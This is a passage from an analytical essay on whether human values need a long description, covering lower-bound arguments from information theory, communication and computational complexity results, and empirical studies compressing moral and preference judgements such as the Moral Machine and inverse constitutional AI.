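Defenders of the thesis reply that many drives would survive reflection because people who have them want to keep them. A father who loves his son does not want to stop loving him, and someone who enjoys variety does not want to become content with monotony. Defenders also argue that even utilitarianism is less simple than it looks. A utilitarian has to decide whether running the same happy computer program twice produces twice as much happiness, and how to compare worlds that contain infinitely many people. Dai answers that few utilitarians had reason to be so precise until recently. Settling such questions would lengthen the theory, but perhaps by a few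 pages, far less than 750 books.

A commenter below Arbital's entry makes a practical reply: what matters for now is whether people are confident enough to commit irrevocably to one exact statement of what they want, and they plainly aren't. The commenter thinks this would be true even if everyone were certain that they wanted only as much diamond as possible. The reply supports the thesis for now, because the thesis requires only that no short goal be reliably knowable. It doesn't support the claim that human values require a long description.

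Dai also concluded that if the evolutionary argument worked for values after reflection, it would show that anyone who thinks her own values are simple is mistaken about herself. If it doesn't, its defenders can say only that her plans would be bad by the defenders' values. Two people who start with different intuitions may also hold different values after reflection, so a convinced hedonist could have simple values while someone else's remained complex.

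## How a minimum complexity can be proved

A single example could show that human value is simple. If somebody wrote down an adequate theory in 5,000 bits, the description length of human value would be at most 5,000 bits, which computer scientists call an upper bound. Showing that value is complex requires a lower bound, a proof or argument that no theory below a certain complexity is adequate. A lower bound is much harder to get because it has to exclude every shorter theory, including those nobody has thought of, and there are about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ programs shorter than 5,000 bits.

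Even with unlimited time, a computer could not prove a minimum complexity by running all the shorter programs and checking that none of them gives the right verdicts. Some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. A program that has run for a century may be stuck in a loop or about to print the right verdicts.

### Chaitin's limit

In the early 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that cleverer mathematics does not remove the obstacle. He considered formal systems, which consist of fixed axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check. For any such system that proves only true statements, there is a constant L such that the system cannot prove

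K(s) > L

for any particular string s, although the statement is true of all but a finite number of strings.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a system's axioms and rules, together with instructions for searching through its proofs one by one, take 10,000 bits. The program looks for a proof that some string has a description length above 11,000 bits, and prints the first such string it finds. Writing the number 11,000 into the program takes 14 more bits. If the search ever succeeded, this 10,014-bit program would print a string that no program of 11,000 bits or fewer can print. So the search never succeeds, and the system contains no such proof about any string.

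A record of somebody's moral verdicts is also a string. In this system, nobody could prove that the record needs more than the 16,000 bits that fit on Arbital's one page of code, even if it needs a million pages. Adding axioms raises the limit by only about as many bits as the new axioms take to write. Adding the axiom that this record needs more than a page would assume what was to be proved.

Chaitin's theorem gives no support to the view that value is simple, and it leaves several ways to argue for a minimum. One can prove that most members of a large class of strings are complex without identifying any of them. One can also bound something other than length, such as memory. A time limit helps in principle too. If a theory must reach its verdicts within a million steps, every program either finishes in time or drops out, and a computer could try them all. (There are more than 10³⁰ programs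 shorter than 100 bits, so at a billion programs per second this would take about 40 trillion years.)

Finally, one can rely on evidence about where a string came from. Someone who records a million tosses of a fair coin can be nearly certain that no program much shorter than a million bits prints the record. They can't prove this, but they can be confident of it because of what they know about coins.

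### Counting patterns of verdicts

Suppose that, however we answer yes or no to each of m cases, some theory in a class gives the same answers. The cases are then independent within that class, because the verdict on one doesn't restrict the verdicts on the others. There are 2ᵐ possible patterns of verdicts but only 2ᵐ − 1 programs shorter than m bits, so at least one of the theories needs a program of at least m bits.

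Cases that look separate are often not independent. Suppose a theory counts only pleasure and knowledge, and the one open question is how much pleasure a unit of knowledge is worth. We ask whether it is worth more than 1 unit of pleasure, more than 2, and so on up to 1,000. Anyone who says yes to 500 must also say yes to every smaller number, so the thousand questions have only 1,001 possible patterns of answers, and ten bits are enough to specify any one of them.

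The formulas for combining ten yes-or-no features can be compared in the same way. Each case is a comparison between an outcome with one or more of the features and an outcome with none, and the verdict is whether the first is better. If the values of the features add, a theory can give every pattern of verdicts on the ten outcomes that have one feature each, but not on any set of eleven outcomes. The largest set on which every pattern is possible has 55 outcomes if features also interact in pairs, and 1,023 if every combination can have its own effect. These maximums of 10, 55 and 1,023 equal the numbers of weights in the three formulas.

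The number of weights in a theory is not always a good guide to its length. Suppose a million cases are numbered, and a theory's verdict on each case is yes if the corresponding binary digit of a single number w is 1. This theory has only one weight, so it would seem very simple to someone counting its parameters or basic values, but it can produce every pattern of verdicts because w can have a million digits.

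The counting argument proves that some theory in a class is long, but not that the theory which fits human values is one of the long ones. For example, the formula for the man who enjoys a beating belongs to the class with 1,023 weights, but it is short because all but three of its weights are zero.

Differences between people show which patterns of value can occur, but counting those patterns can prove a minimum of only about 32 bits. If every possible pattern of views on m moral questions were held by someone alive, any language for describing people's values would need at least m bits for some of them. Fewer than 2³³ people are alive, so even a survey of everyone could find every pattern on at most 32 questions.

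### Allowing for mistakes

A theory that may make some mistakes can be shorter. Suppose it has to match a pattern of m verdicts but may be wrong in a share e of the cases, where e is at most a half. Each theory is then adequate for its own pattern of verdicts and for all the patterns close enough to it. There are at most 2 to the power H(e)m of these, where

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

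Covering all 2ᵐ patterns therefore takes at least 2 to the power (1 − H(e))m theories, and most patterns need a theory of about

(1 − H(e)) × m bits or more.

If the theory may be wrong in 10% of cases, H(e) is about 0.47, so capturing patternless verdicts requires about 0.53 bits per case. The requirement is 0.92 bits if the theory may be wrong in 1% of cases, 0.19 at 25%, and zero at 50%. Allowing a few mistakes therefore shortens a theory of patternless verdicts much less than one might expect from everyday rules of thumb, which work because ordinary cases have patterns.

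The formula counts every mistake equally. Ranking all of the woman's thousand films takes about 8,500 bits, but naming her favourite takes only ten. A lower bound for matching verdicts is therefore not a lower bound for achieving good results.

### Memory and the number of states

People can also prove a minimum for kinds of complexity other than length. For example, a theory that takes promises into account needs some record of the past, and one can work out exactly how much.

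Suppose a woman may have any of five promises outstanding. Take two histories that differ only in whether she has paid her sister the £100 she promised. If she now gives her last £100 to a neighbour, that is wrong if she has not paid her sister and harmless if she has. A machine that was in the same internal state after both histories would give the same verdict on the gift, so it would be wrong about one of them. The same argument applies to any two combinations of outstanding promises, so the machine needs a different state for each of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

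This bound holds for every possible machine, and Chaitin's theorem does not block it, because it sets a minimum for the number of states, not for the length of the program. But 32 states require only five bits of memory, one for each promise, and the program is short. It sets a promise's bit to 1 when she makes the promise, sets it to 0 when she keeps it, and classifies as wrong any act that prevents her from keeping a promise whose bit is 1. With a hundred promises, the machine needs more than 10³⁰ states but only a hundred bits of memory, and the program hardly changes.

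So the same thing can have an enormous minimum complexity on one measure and a tiny complexity on another. Order dimension is another example, since a pattern of judgements that needs a hundred rankings may take one sentence to describe. Anyone who claims to have proved that morality is complex should therefore say which measure of complexity they mean.

### How many examples a learner needs

Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it misjudges no more than a share ε of new cases of the same kind.

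Suppose that the correct theory is one of the 2ᴸ theories that fit in exactly L bits, and that the learner adopts any theory consistent with every example so far. Then

(1/ε) × (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough. The reasoning is that a theory which is wrong about more than a share ε of cases has a small chance of surviving so many random examples. The chance is so small that, even with 2ᴸ theories to test, the probability that any bad one survives is at most δ. For theories of 1,000 bits, with 10% of mistakes allowed and 99% confidence, about 7,000 examples will do. For theories as long as one page of code, the figure is about 111,000.

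A short theory is therefore learnable from fairly few examples, at least for a learner with enough computing power to find it. Learning it exactly can take many more. A rule that forbids only one act out of a million takes about 20 bits to state, but a learner who sees acts at random needs about 700,000 of them for an even chance of seeing the forbidden one. A theory that can be learned from few examples may also be very long. A learner choosing between two theories of a billion bits each may need only one example, a case where the theories give different verdicts. The number of examples needed depends on the length of the theory, what the learner already knows, which cases she sees and how accurate she has to be.

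The number of judgements needed also depends on whose values she must learn. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) claim in *Position* that developers who train language models on people's comparisons of their answers collect between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons, but would need 10 to 100 million to represent people around the world. They call a way of behaving representative if its estimated average value to people is close enough to the true average. For any one way of behaving, rated from 0 to 1, a standard statistical inequality implies that about 38,000 randomly chosen people would give an average accurate to 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, however large the population. Tens of millions would be needed only if the estimates had to be accurate across many ways of behaving and many contexts at once. Even if that many comparisons are needed, the theory that summarises them could still be short.

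### How much people must tell each other

Another line of research measures the communication needed for people and AI systems to agree. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. An objective gives each possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in, and each has some private information. They send one another messages and update their beliefs until, for every objective j and every pair of agents i and k,

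Pr(|Eᵢ[fⱼ] − Eₖ[fⱼ]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

where Eᵢ[fⱼ] is the score that agent i expects. In other words, any two agents probably have nearly the same expectation of how well each objective is met.

Nayebi proves an upper bound by describing a method that always works. For each objective, the agents first exchange messages until their beliefs are compatible with a common starting point. They then keep reporting their expectations until these are close enough. If D is the largest number of states that any objective involves, the total number of messages is at most a constant times

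MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

Doubling the number of agents can therefore multiply the second term by 128. The bound stays the same if agents report only whether an expectation is high, medium or low in each message.

The lower bound applies to every possible method of communication. For some objectives and starting beliefs, the agents must exchange at least a constant times

MN² log(1/ε)

bits. Ten times as many objectives make this minimum ten times larger, and ten times as many agents make it a hundred times larger. Adding assumptions about how the agents communicate gives higher minimums, and for one family of methods the minimum also grows with the number of states.

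Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. The theorem supports this only if there are an enormous number of separate objectives, for example one for every state of the world. With a hundred objectives, the lower bound is only a hundred times what it is for one. The theorem assumes the number of objectives, so it can't be used to work out how many values people have. The bound is also for the worst case, in which objectives and beliefs are chosen to make agreement hard.

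The number of bits that agents exchange also does not measure how long their theory is. Suppose that two people each know a secret number, and that an outcome is better when the sum of the two numbers is larger. This theory takes one line, but the two people must still exchange information to find out how good the outcome is, and they must exchange more to get a more accurate answer. The hard objective in the proof in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi 2025), an earlier version of the paper, is a simple sum of the agents' private numbers. Conversely, two people who already share a theory of a billion bits and have the same information need not exchange anything.

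Nayebi's most striking figure concerns two agents with limited computing power who discuss a single objective and start from common beliefs. Even when they are allowed to differ by as much as half the scale, the formula gives about 10 to the power 10¹³ computing operations, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. This figure comes from an upper bound on how long one particular method might take, and a better method could be much faster. However, Nayebi also proves that methods of this general kind can take a time that grows exponentially with the number of states when the agents' beliefs differ over a very rare event that they can discover only by sampling.

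### How hard a theory is to apply

Stenseke studies how much time an agent needs to follow a moral theory. In the easiest version of the problem, a consequentialist can ask an oracle how good the outcome of any course of action would be. Choosing the best of n single acts takes n questions. If she can combine acts, and their values interact like the tastes of the salad ingredients, she may have to ask about every combination. Four possible acts give 15 combinations, or 64 if the order of the acts matters. Ten give 1,023, or 9,864,100 if the order matters.

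Real agents have no oracle and must work out the consequences themselves. Bayesian networks are a common way to represent causes and effects. They are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. Computing exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also solve a huge family of other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Even approximating the probabilities to a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard. These results apply to networks in general, but some networks are much easier. If the events form a chain, each caused only by the one before it, the calculation is quick even with a thousand events.

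An agent who follows rules may still have to predict how others will respond to them or work out whether her duties are consistent, and both problems can be intractable. Stenseke argues that agents who try to learn virtue from experience face similar limits, and that perfect moral machines are impossible. These limits matter much less if we only want good answers in the cases that actually come up, since those may have a structure that makes them easy to solve.

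None of this shows that a moral theory must be long. "Never start a machine that will run for ever" is one short sentence, but Turing's result implies that no procedure can apply it correctly to every machine. A list of a million patternless verdicts is long but easy to apply, because one only has to look up the case.

| Theory | Length | What applying it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a hundred promises | A few sentences | A hundred bits of memory |
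| Make the best salad when thirty ingredients interact in pairs | 465 numbers | Exponential time in the worst case, by every known method |
| Never start a machine that will run for ever | One sentence | No procedure works for every machine |
| Follow a list of a million patternless verdicts | About a million bits | One look-up |

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, distinguish two reasons why a moral problem takes effort. The breadth of an agent's picture of a problem is the number of people or groups in it plus the number of interactions between them. Its depth is the number of steps into the future that she considers. They argue that recording the picture takes an effort at least proportional to its breadth b, and that following one course of events takes an effort at least proportional to b × H, where H is the depth. They then assume that the total cost has the form

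αb + βbHᵖ,

where α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. If p is 1 and the budget is large, an agent who doubles the breadth of her picture can look only about half as far ahead.

Their example is a moderator who wants to reduce polarisation in a group of two extremists, two moderates and a person who connects them. She can sanction only the extremists, or the connector as well. Over two steps, sanctioning all three scores better (−0.088 against −0.297). But sanctions cause resentment, which fades slowly. Over ten steps, sanctioning only the extremists scores better (−0.581 against −0.715), and it remains better in the long run. A moderator whose picture of the group doesn't distinguish the connector from the extremists cannot choose this option, because she must treat all three alike.

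The trade-off between breadth and depth follows from the cost formula, which Kanwal and colleagues chose partly because it is easy to work with. They describe their minimum costs as conjectures. The framework still helps separate values from the effort of applying them. Both moderators have the same aim and disagree only because one looks further ahead. An irregular set of verdicts could therefore come from a short theory of value that people apply with various shortcuts. A theory of the underlying values would not need to describe those shortcuts unless it also had to reproduce the verdicts.

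Speed and brevity can also conflict. In the same framework, a virtuous person relies on dispositions acquired through experience rather than calculating consequences. Fully describing those dispositions might take far more bits than a short theory that would produce the same decisions after years of calculation. If an adequate theory must be quick enough for people to use, it may have to be longer than the shortest description of their values.

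### A procedure for establishing a minimum

These results suggest how somebody could try to show that a theory of human value must have at least a certain length:

1. Choose the target, such as one woman's considered judgements, or what she would value after reflection.
2. Choose the language for stating theories before looking at her verdicts, so as not to build the answers into it.
3. Choose the range of cases, and do not select them for being awkward unless the theory is only meant to cover awkward cases.
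4. Say how many mistakes the theory may make, and whether they all count equally.
5. Show that the verdicts are independent enough that no shorter theory could give them with so few mistakes.

The first four steps are choices, and they determine how much evidence the fifth requires. If the theory is allowed to be wrong in 10% of cases, a thousand patternless yes-or-no verdicts would establish a minimum of only about 531 bits, or about 66 characters of text. Showing that a theory needs more than one page of code would take about 30,000 such verdicts. One person judging a case a minute for eight hours a day could supply them in about nine weeks. Proving a minimum of a million bits would take 1.9 million verdicts and, at the same pace, nearly eleven years.

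But collecting the verdicts would be easier than showing that they are independent, which a list of answers alone can't establish. The first million binary digits of π look random by the usual tests, yet a short program prints them all. Similarly, if nobody can find a pattern in a woman's verdicts, there may still be one that nobody has thought of. As with the coin, a convincing argument for independence would have to draw on knowledge of how the verdicts arise, and give some reason to think that most of them could have been different while the others stayed the same.

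The evolutionary account of human drives gives a rough reason of this kind. Our ancestors could perhaps have evolved to love their children without also evolving a taste for sugar, but it is much harder to believe that they could have evolved to love their sons and not their daughters without many other changes. Drives with a common origin tend to vary together, and one drive affects a person's verdicts on thousands of cases. There must therefore be fewer independent facts about what people value than there are verdicts, but the evolutionary account gives no estimate of how many fewer.

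The mathematical work does not supply the missing number either. Nayebi takes the number of objectives as given, Stenseke asks how hard theories are to apply, and Kanwal and colleagues assume a fixed standard of welfare. Evidence against independence is easier to get. If a computer can use a person's verdicts on some cases to predict her verdicts on others, the verdicts are not independent, and the prediction program gives an upper bound on how long a theory of them has to be.

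## How compressible measured moral judgements are

Psychologists and computer scientists have written many programs that predict people's moral verdicts. If a program with only a few adjustable numbers predicts well, a short theory is adequate for those cases, for anyone who can tolerate its mistakes. If it predicts badly, it may lack principles that people use, or people's answers may be partly random, in which case no theory would do much better.

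To tell whether a short model's errors come from randomness in people's answers or from structure the model lacks, researchers can fit a second, more flexible model to the same answers. The short model might have one weight for each feature that seems to matter. The flexible one is often a neural network with thousands of weights, which can learn almost any pattern if it has enough examples. Researchers then compare how well the two models predict answers to cases that were not used to fit them. Randomness limits both models, so if the flexible one predicts better, that is evidence of structure the short one lacks.

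A small gap between the short and flexible models may only mean that the flexible model had too few examples to learn from. A large gap is evidence against only the short model tested, since a different short model with better features might close it.

### What a neural network found in the Moral Machine

The largest set of moral verdicts comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people which of two groups a driverless car should kill. Edmond Awad and colleagues collected about forty million decisions from more than two hundred countries and published the results in 2018. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths applied the gap method to the 15,226,477 decisions in which both groups were pedestrians.

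These dilemmas involved twenty types of character, including a girl, a doctor, a criminal and a dog. They also varied whether the car had to swerve and who was crossing legally. The short model gave each group a value

v = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ,

where lᵢ is the number of characters of type i in the group and uᵢ is the weight on that type. Each fₘ is 1 if a principle applies to the group and 0 if it does not, and λₘ is the strength of the principle. There were two principles at first, a penalty for a group that the car could spare only by swerving and a penalty for crossing illegally. The greater the difference in value between the groups, the more likely people were, according to the model, to save the better one.

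| Model | Weights | Accuracy on held-out dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| The two principles alone | 2 | 63.0% |
| The characters alone | 20 | 71.9% |
| Characters and principles | 22 | 75.6% |
| Final model with added features | 211 | 76.8% |
| Neural network | More than 3,000 | 76.8% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The network beat guessing by 26.8 percentage points, and the model with 22 weights beat guessing by 25.6, about 96% of the network's improvement.

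To find what the 22 weights missed, Agrawal and colleagues could have looked for the dilemmas where the short model was furthest from people's recorded choices. But in a large dataset the biggest errors are often flukes. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans and spare a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% did so. If y is the recorded answer, f the predictable part of it and g the short model's prediction, the average squared error is

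E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²,

where σ² is the noise. Even a perfect theory, with g equal to f, would still have an error of σ². The researchers therefore compared the short model with the network, which had predicted 17% for the strange dilemma, and looked for cases where the two disagreed.

Many of these were choices between a human and an animal. When a person was crossing illegally in the car's path and the car could swerve into an animal that was crossing legally, most participants chose to swerve. The short model often predicted the opposite, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between the two characters. Agrawal and colleagues added a principle that favours humans over animals, and five more for age, sex, fitness, social status and the number of characters on each side. Later they added exceptions and combinations,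 such as a much weaker preference for humans who were criminals. In a follow-up experiment where the car was heading towards a human who was crossing legally, 88% of participants saved a homeless man rather than a dog, but only 65% saved a criminal.

Some verdicts did not fit any sum of separate scores. When a girl was crossing illegally in the car's path, 66% of people saved her rather than an old woman. When a woman was added to each side, only 53% saved the girl's side. If each side's value were a sum, adding the same woman to both wouldn't change the difference between them. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child for breaking the law but hold an accompanying adult responsible. So values do interact, as Moore thought, but here all the added features and interactions improved accuracy by only 1.2 points.

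At ten bits per weight, the final model's weights take 2,110 bits, about an eighth of a page of code, not counting the definitions of its features. "Humans against animals" is one phrase for anyone who knows which characters are animals, but Agrawal and colleagues estimate that a model given only the number of each character would need interactions among at least twenty inputs to express it. Their purely statistical search, which began with 1,562 features made from single inputs, pairs and triples, never got above 75.9%. The final model is therefore short only for a reader who already has the relevant human concepts, so the 2,110 bits are a conditional description length.

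A table of the majority's choice in every dilemma matches 80.4% of the answers, compared with the network's 76.8%. No theory that gives everyone the same verdict can do better than the table on this dataset. But the researchers tested the table on the same answers they had used to build it, so part of its advantage comes from memorising noise. The 3.6-point gap may also include structure that the network missed, though we can't tell how much from these figures.

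### Disagreement between people

The other 19.6% of answers went against the majority in the same dilemma. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) mostly study AI systems, but they also reanalyse human choices from the Moral Machine. They assume that each choice comes from one of several rankings of possible victims, with some random guessing.

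Combining several consistent rankings can produce an inconsistent one. Suppose a third of people rank three victims in the order A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Someone who saw only these majorities might conclude that people's values follow no order, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

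Chawla and colleagues estimate that the human answers contain the equivalent of about 2.6 rankings, where two equally common rankings would count as exactly 2. This disagreement adds little to the length of a theory. Writing down any ranking of the fifty items takes at most about 214 bits, so three rankings take at most about 640. Describing which people hold which ranking would take more bits, and we can't tell from the pooled answers whether individuals stick to one ranking or move between several.

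Judgements about ownership seem to vary in more ways. *Who Owns That?* (2026) analyses 108 people's answers with principal component analysis, which replaces many answers with fewer scores, each a weighted sum of the originals. It took eighteen components to account for 80% of the variance. But the method measures how people depart from the average answer. If all 108 agreed on a very intricate rule, there would be no variance to explain, while careless answers would increase the number of components. The eighteen components are therefore better evidence of how people differ than of how long a theory of their shared judgements must be.

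### Who should get the kidney

Studies of individuals avoid the problem of averages. In one common design, participants choose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to make sixty of these choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order.

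The analysis of the larger study covered 52 people who had answered at least half the questions. They gave their own more frequent answer about 99% of the time on three easy pairs of patients, and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs. Only five people never changed an answer on any of the six pairs. Participants changed their answers more often when a model of their priorities gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that many of the changes were on close calls.

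Inconsistency limits how accurate any theory can be. If a woman chooses the same patient on 86% of days, a theory with a fixed verdict can match at most 86% of her answers to that question. Her own answer on one day would predict her answer on another less accurately than that. If the days are independent, the two answers agree with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76%.

Inconsistency can also make values look more complex than they are. An exact record of the respondent's answers must include each departure from her usual choice. If the departures follow no pattern, this takes about 0.58 bits per answer, or nearly 600 bits for a thousand answers, though her underlying view may be as short as "the patient with children comes first". A theory of her considered judgements does not need to reproduce these departures.

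Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and measured how often two models of the same person agreed across all possible pairs of patients. For one flexible type of model, average agreement was 80%. The same test on simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly gave 89%, so some of the disagreement came from having only sixty choices per session. The nine-point difference is a rough measure of how much real people's answers vary between sessions.

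The models in such studies are often linear, so each extra year of life or each extra dependent always counts for the same amount. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed twenty members of the American public and found that ten did not reason this way. Three cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. Four counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five to ten years, because the interviewers had told them this was the average life expectancy on dialysis. Many ignored small differences, and some used certain features only to break ties. Four people changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of some of their judgements.

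Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models fail to capture how people make moral decisions. That is a good reason not to use a linear model to choose between patients on someone's behalf, but a threshold such as "ignore the waiting list below five years" adds only one number to a theory. A theory for all twenty people would be longer, since they used different thresholds and disagreed about whether crimes or drinking should matter, but each person's rule might fit in a paragraph. The interviews also depend on people's own accounts of their reasons, and the experiment with switched photographs showed that people readily explain choices they never made.

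### Rebuilding preferences from written principles

The data that developers use to train language models cover a far wider range of questions. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) treat explaining these choices as a compression problem. They look for a list of at most n principles, in ordinary language, that lets a language model reproduce as many of the choices as possible. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers start with written principles and use them to train a model.

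Their program shows a language model many pairs of answers and people's choices between them, then asks it to suggest reasons for those choices. It merges similar suggestions, tests each one on the data and keeps those that predict the choices best. On ordinary preferences, the language model agreed with people about as often without the resulting principles as with them. The researchers therefore reversed every choice in one dataset, so that the worse answer counted as better. The model then matched 27% of held-out choices without principles and 66% with them. In a larger version of the test, the figures were 34% and 61%.

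These figures are conditional on everything the language model already contains. A few principles were enough to indicate that the preferences were reversed, but they did not have to specify what makes an answer helpful or polite. That information is in the model's weights, which take billions of bits to store.

The principles that predict people's choices may not be ones that people accept. Findeis and colleagues found that, in one dataset, the principle "choose the answer with a numbered list" matched people's preferences in about 73% of the cases where it applied. Hardly anyone values numbered lists for their own sake. People may have preferred those answers because the answers were clearer, or because they were reading quickly. Findeis and colleagues describe their lists of principles as lossy compressions, and say that quite different lists may explain the same data equally well.

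Later results are similar. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested lists of thirty principles on three datasets, with six sets of language models. On average, a model that read the list matched 64.5% of held-out choices. At sixty characters per principle, the list fills nearly a page, but it improved accuracy by only about 15 points over guessing. The study does not show how much of the remaining 35% reflects structure in people's judgements that the principles missed, because people who compare chatbot answers also disagree and make mistakes.

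Clifford and colleagues found that the lists leave out how to combine the principles. One can ask a language model to weigh them, or count each principle as one vote and go with the majority. With the same thirty principles, the two methods agreed on only 73% of choices. Rewriting the vaguer principles raised this to 78%. In 27% of the cases where two different language models both treated a principle as applicable, they also differed on which answer it favoured. Two people could therefore accept the same list of principles and still reach opposite verdicts in a large share of cases.

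Principal components seem to compress preferences much further. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) represented each answer as a list of numbers taken from inside a language model. For about 550,000 pairs of answers, they subtracted the rejected answer's numbers from the preferred answer's and extracted the main components of the differences. With the smaller of their models, the first component alone was right on 73.5% of a standard set of comparisons, compared with 73.3% for a conventional scoring rule trained on the same data.

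One component did not capture everything, however. On comparisons about humour, the conventional rule was right 69% of the time, while the best single component was right 96%. Luo and colleagues picked that component from the top hundred after seeing the results, which exaggerates its accuracy. But if a hundred guessers answered about eighty comparisons at random, the best would score only around 65%, so luck can't explain most of the difference.

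Calling this one component understates its length, because it consists of 2,048 weights on features from a network with about two billion parameters. Earlier developers had trained that network to predict human preferences.

### Moral grammar and moral foundations

Some psychologists think a few principles underlie moral judgement everywhere. The legal scholar John Mikhail compares them to the rules of grammar. He thinks people unconsciously apply rules much like those of criminal law. One forbids intentionally harming another person's body. Another, the principle of double effect, permits some harms that are side effects of doing good, but forbids causing the same harms as a means to that good.

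These rules explain why most people think it permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but wrong to push a man in front of it to save the five. That is a good result for such a short theory, but Mikhail developed it with trolley cases in mind, so they are a weaker test than held-out cases would be. People's verdicts are also somewhat unstable. Boerstler and colleagues cite a study in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their verdicts on dilemmas of this sort when asked again.

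The doctrine of double effect would do little to predict people's choices in the Moral Machine, where the car never kills anyone as a means and choices depend heavily on who the victims are. Before anyone can apply Mikhail's rules to a story, they have to turn it into a description of who caused what, in what order and with what intention. A program that did this for any story might be far longer than the rules.

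Moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt and others, traces moral judgements to a handful of concerns, originally care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It is best known for predicting differences between groups. American liberals tend to put more weight on care and fairness than on the other three, while conservatives weigh all five more evenly. Predicting a verdict on a particular case is harder, because the theory would also have to specify which foundations the case involves and how much each counts. Without those rules, a list of five foundations is incomplete, just as a list of thirty principles would be. Boerstler and colleagues also report that people's scores on the standard questionnaire are not perfectly stable when they take it twice.

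### How much a designed dilemma can reveal

Short theories have done best on cases with very few features, where their success is partly guaranteed. In the smaller study by Boerstler and colleagues, patients differed in four features with three possible values each, so there were only 81 possible patients. Any ranking of all 81 without ties takes at most about 401 bits to describe, whatever the reasons behind it. No experiment with this design could show that a consistent person needs a longer theory, even if a full account of her values would be far longer.

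The Moral Machine allows millions of dilemmas, but the neural network had only 42 inputs. It could not detect the influence of anything the dilemmas left out, such as a promise to one of the pedestrians, or whether one of them was the participant's daughter. The 1.2-point gap between two models with the same inputs doesn't show whether adding such features would require only a few more weights or reveal many new interactions.

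Researchers also choose cases that participants can easily picture, which excludes most of the cases that worry defenders of complex value. For example, a model could predict every choice about which pedestrians to save and still have no way to rank a universe of brains that feel bliss but have no friends.

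## Whether a theory should match every intuition

A person's intuitions about cases are evidence that her values are complex only if those intuitions are correct. If some are mistaken, a theory that matches them all has to describe the mistakes too, so it will be longer than a theory of her values needs to be. A hedonist can therefore admit that most people would refuse to enter the experience machine and still deny that hedonism has to match their intuition.

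### The price of an exception

A two-part code offers one way to decide whether to lengthen a theory to cover awkward cases. It first states the theory, then lists the cases that the theory gets wrong, so that the two parts together reproduce every verdict. For yes-or-no verdicts, the total length is about

L + log₂ C(n, k),

where L is the length of the theory in bits, n is the number of cases, k is the number of exceptions, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. (Stating k takes a few more bits, which the figures below leave out.) The best theory is the one with the smallest total.

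Suppose a 100-bit theory gets 40 of 1,000 cases wrong. Listing the exceptions takes about 238 bits, for a total of 338. A 250-bit theory that gets only 5 cases wrong needs about 43 bits for its exceptions, so it is better, with a total of 293. If there are only 100 cases, and the short theory gets 4 wrong and the long one none, the totals are about 122 and 250, so the short theory is better. At roughly these error rates, the longer theory starts to have the lower total somewhere between 700 and 800 cases.

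More evidence can therefore justify a longer theory, but only if the new cases are independent of the old ones. If the thousand cases were a hundred cases, each retold ten times with different names, the short theory's 40 exceptions would be 4 exceptions repeated ten times, and listing them would still take only about 22 bits. In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers counts 25 cases under "trolley problem" in the index of one book by Frances Kamm. If most of them test the same two or three reactions, they provide much less evidence than 25 independent verdicts would.

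A two-part code handles careless errors well because they follow no pattern, so listing them takes less space than adding rules to predict them. But it handles shared, systematic errors badly. For example, people tend to care roughly as much about two thousand threatened birds as about two hundred thousand. A short rule that ignores the number of birds would predict their answers, so the code would include that rule in the theory, even though many people regard ignoring the number as a mistake once someone points it out.

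### Overfitting in philosophy

An overfitted model captures the errors in its data along with the pattern. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, a draft chapter of his book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, argues that philosophers often produce overfitted theories. He compares them to scientists fitting a curve. Given ten measurements, a scientist can always find an equation with ten adjustable numbers whose curve passes through every point. If one measurement is wrong, the curve passes through that point too and will probably miss the eleventh. A straight line fits the ten points less closely, but it makes the wrong measurement stand out, so somebody may check it.

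Williamson thinks philosophers are too quick to treat a persuasive counterexample as a refutation. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people whose justified beliefs are true by luck and so don't seem to count as knowledge. Philosophers responded with longer and longer definitions of knowledge, each of which met new counterexamples.

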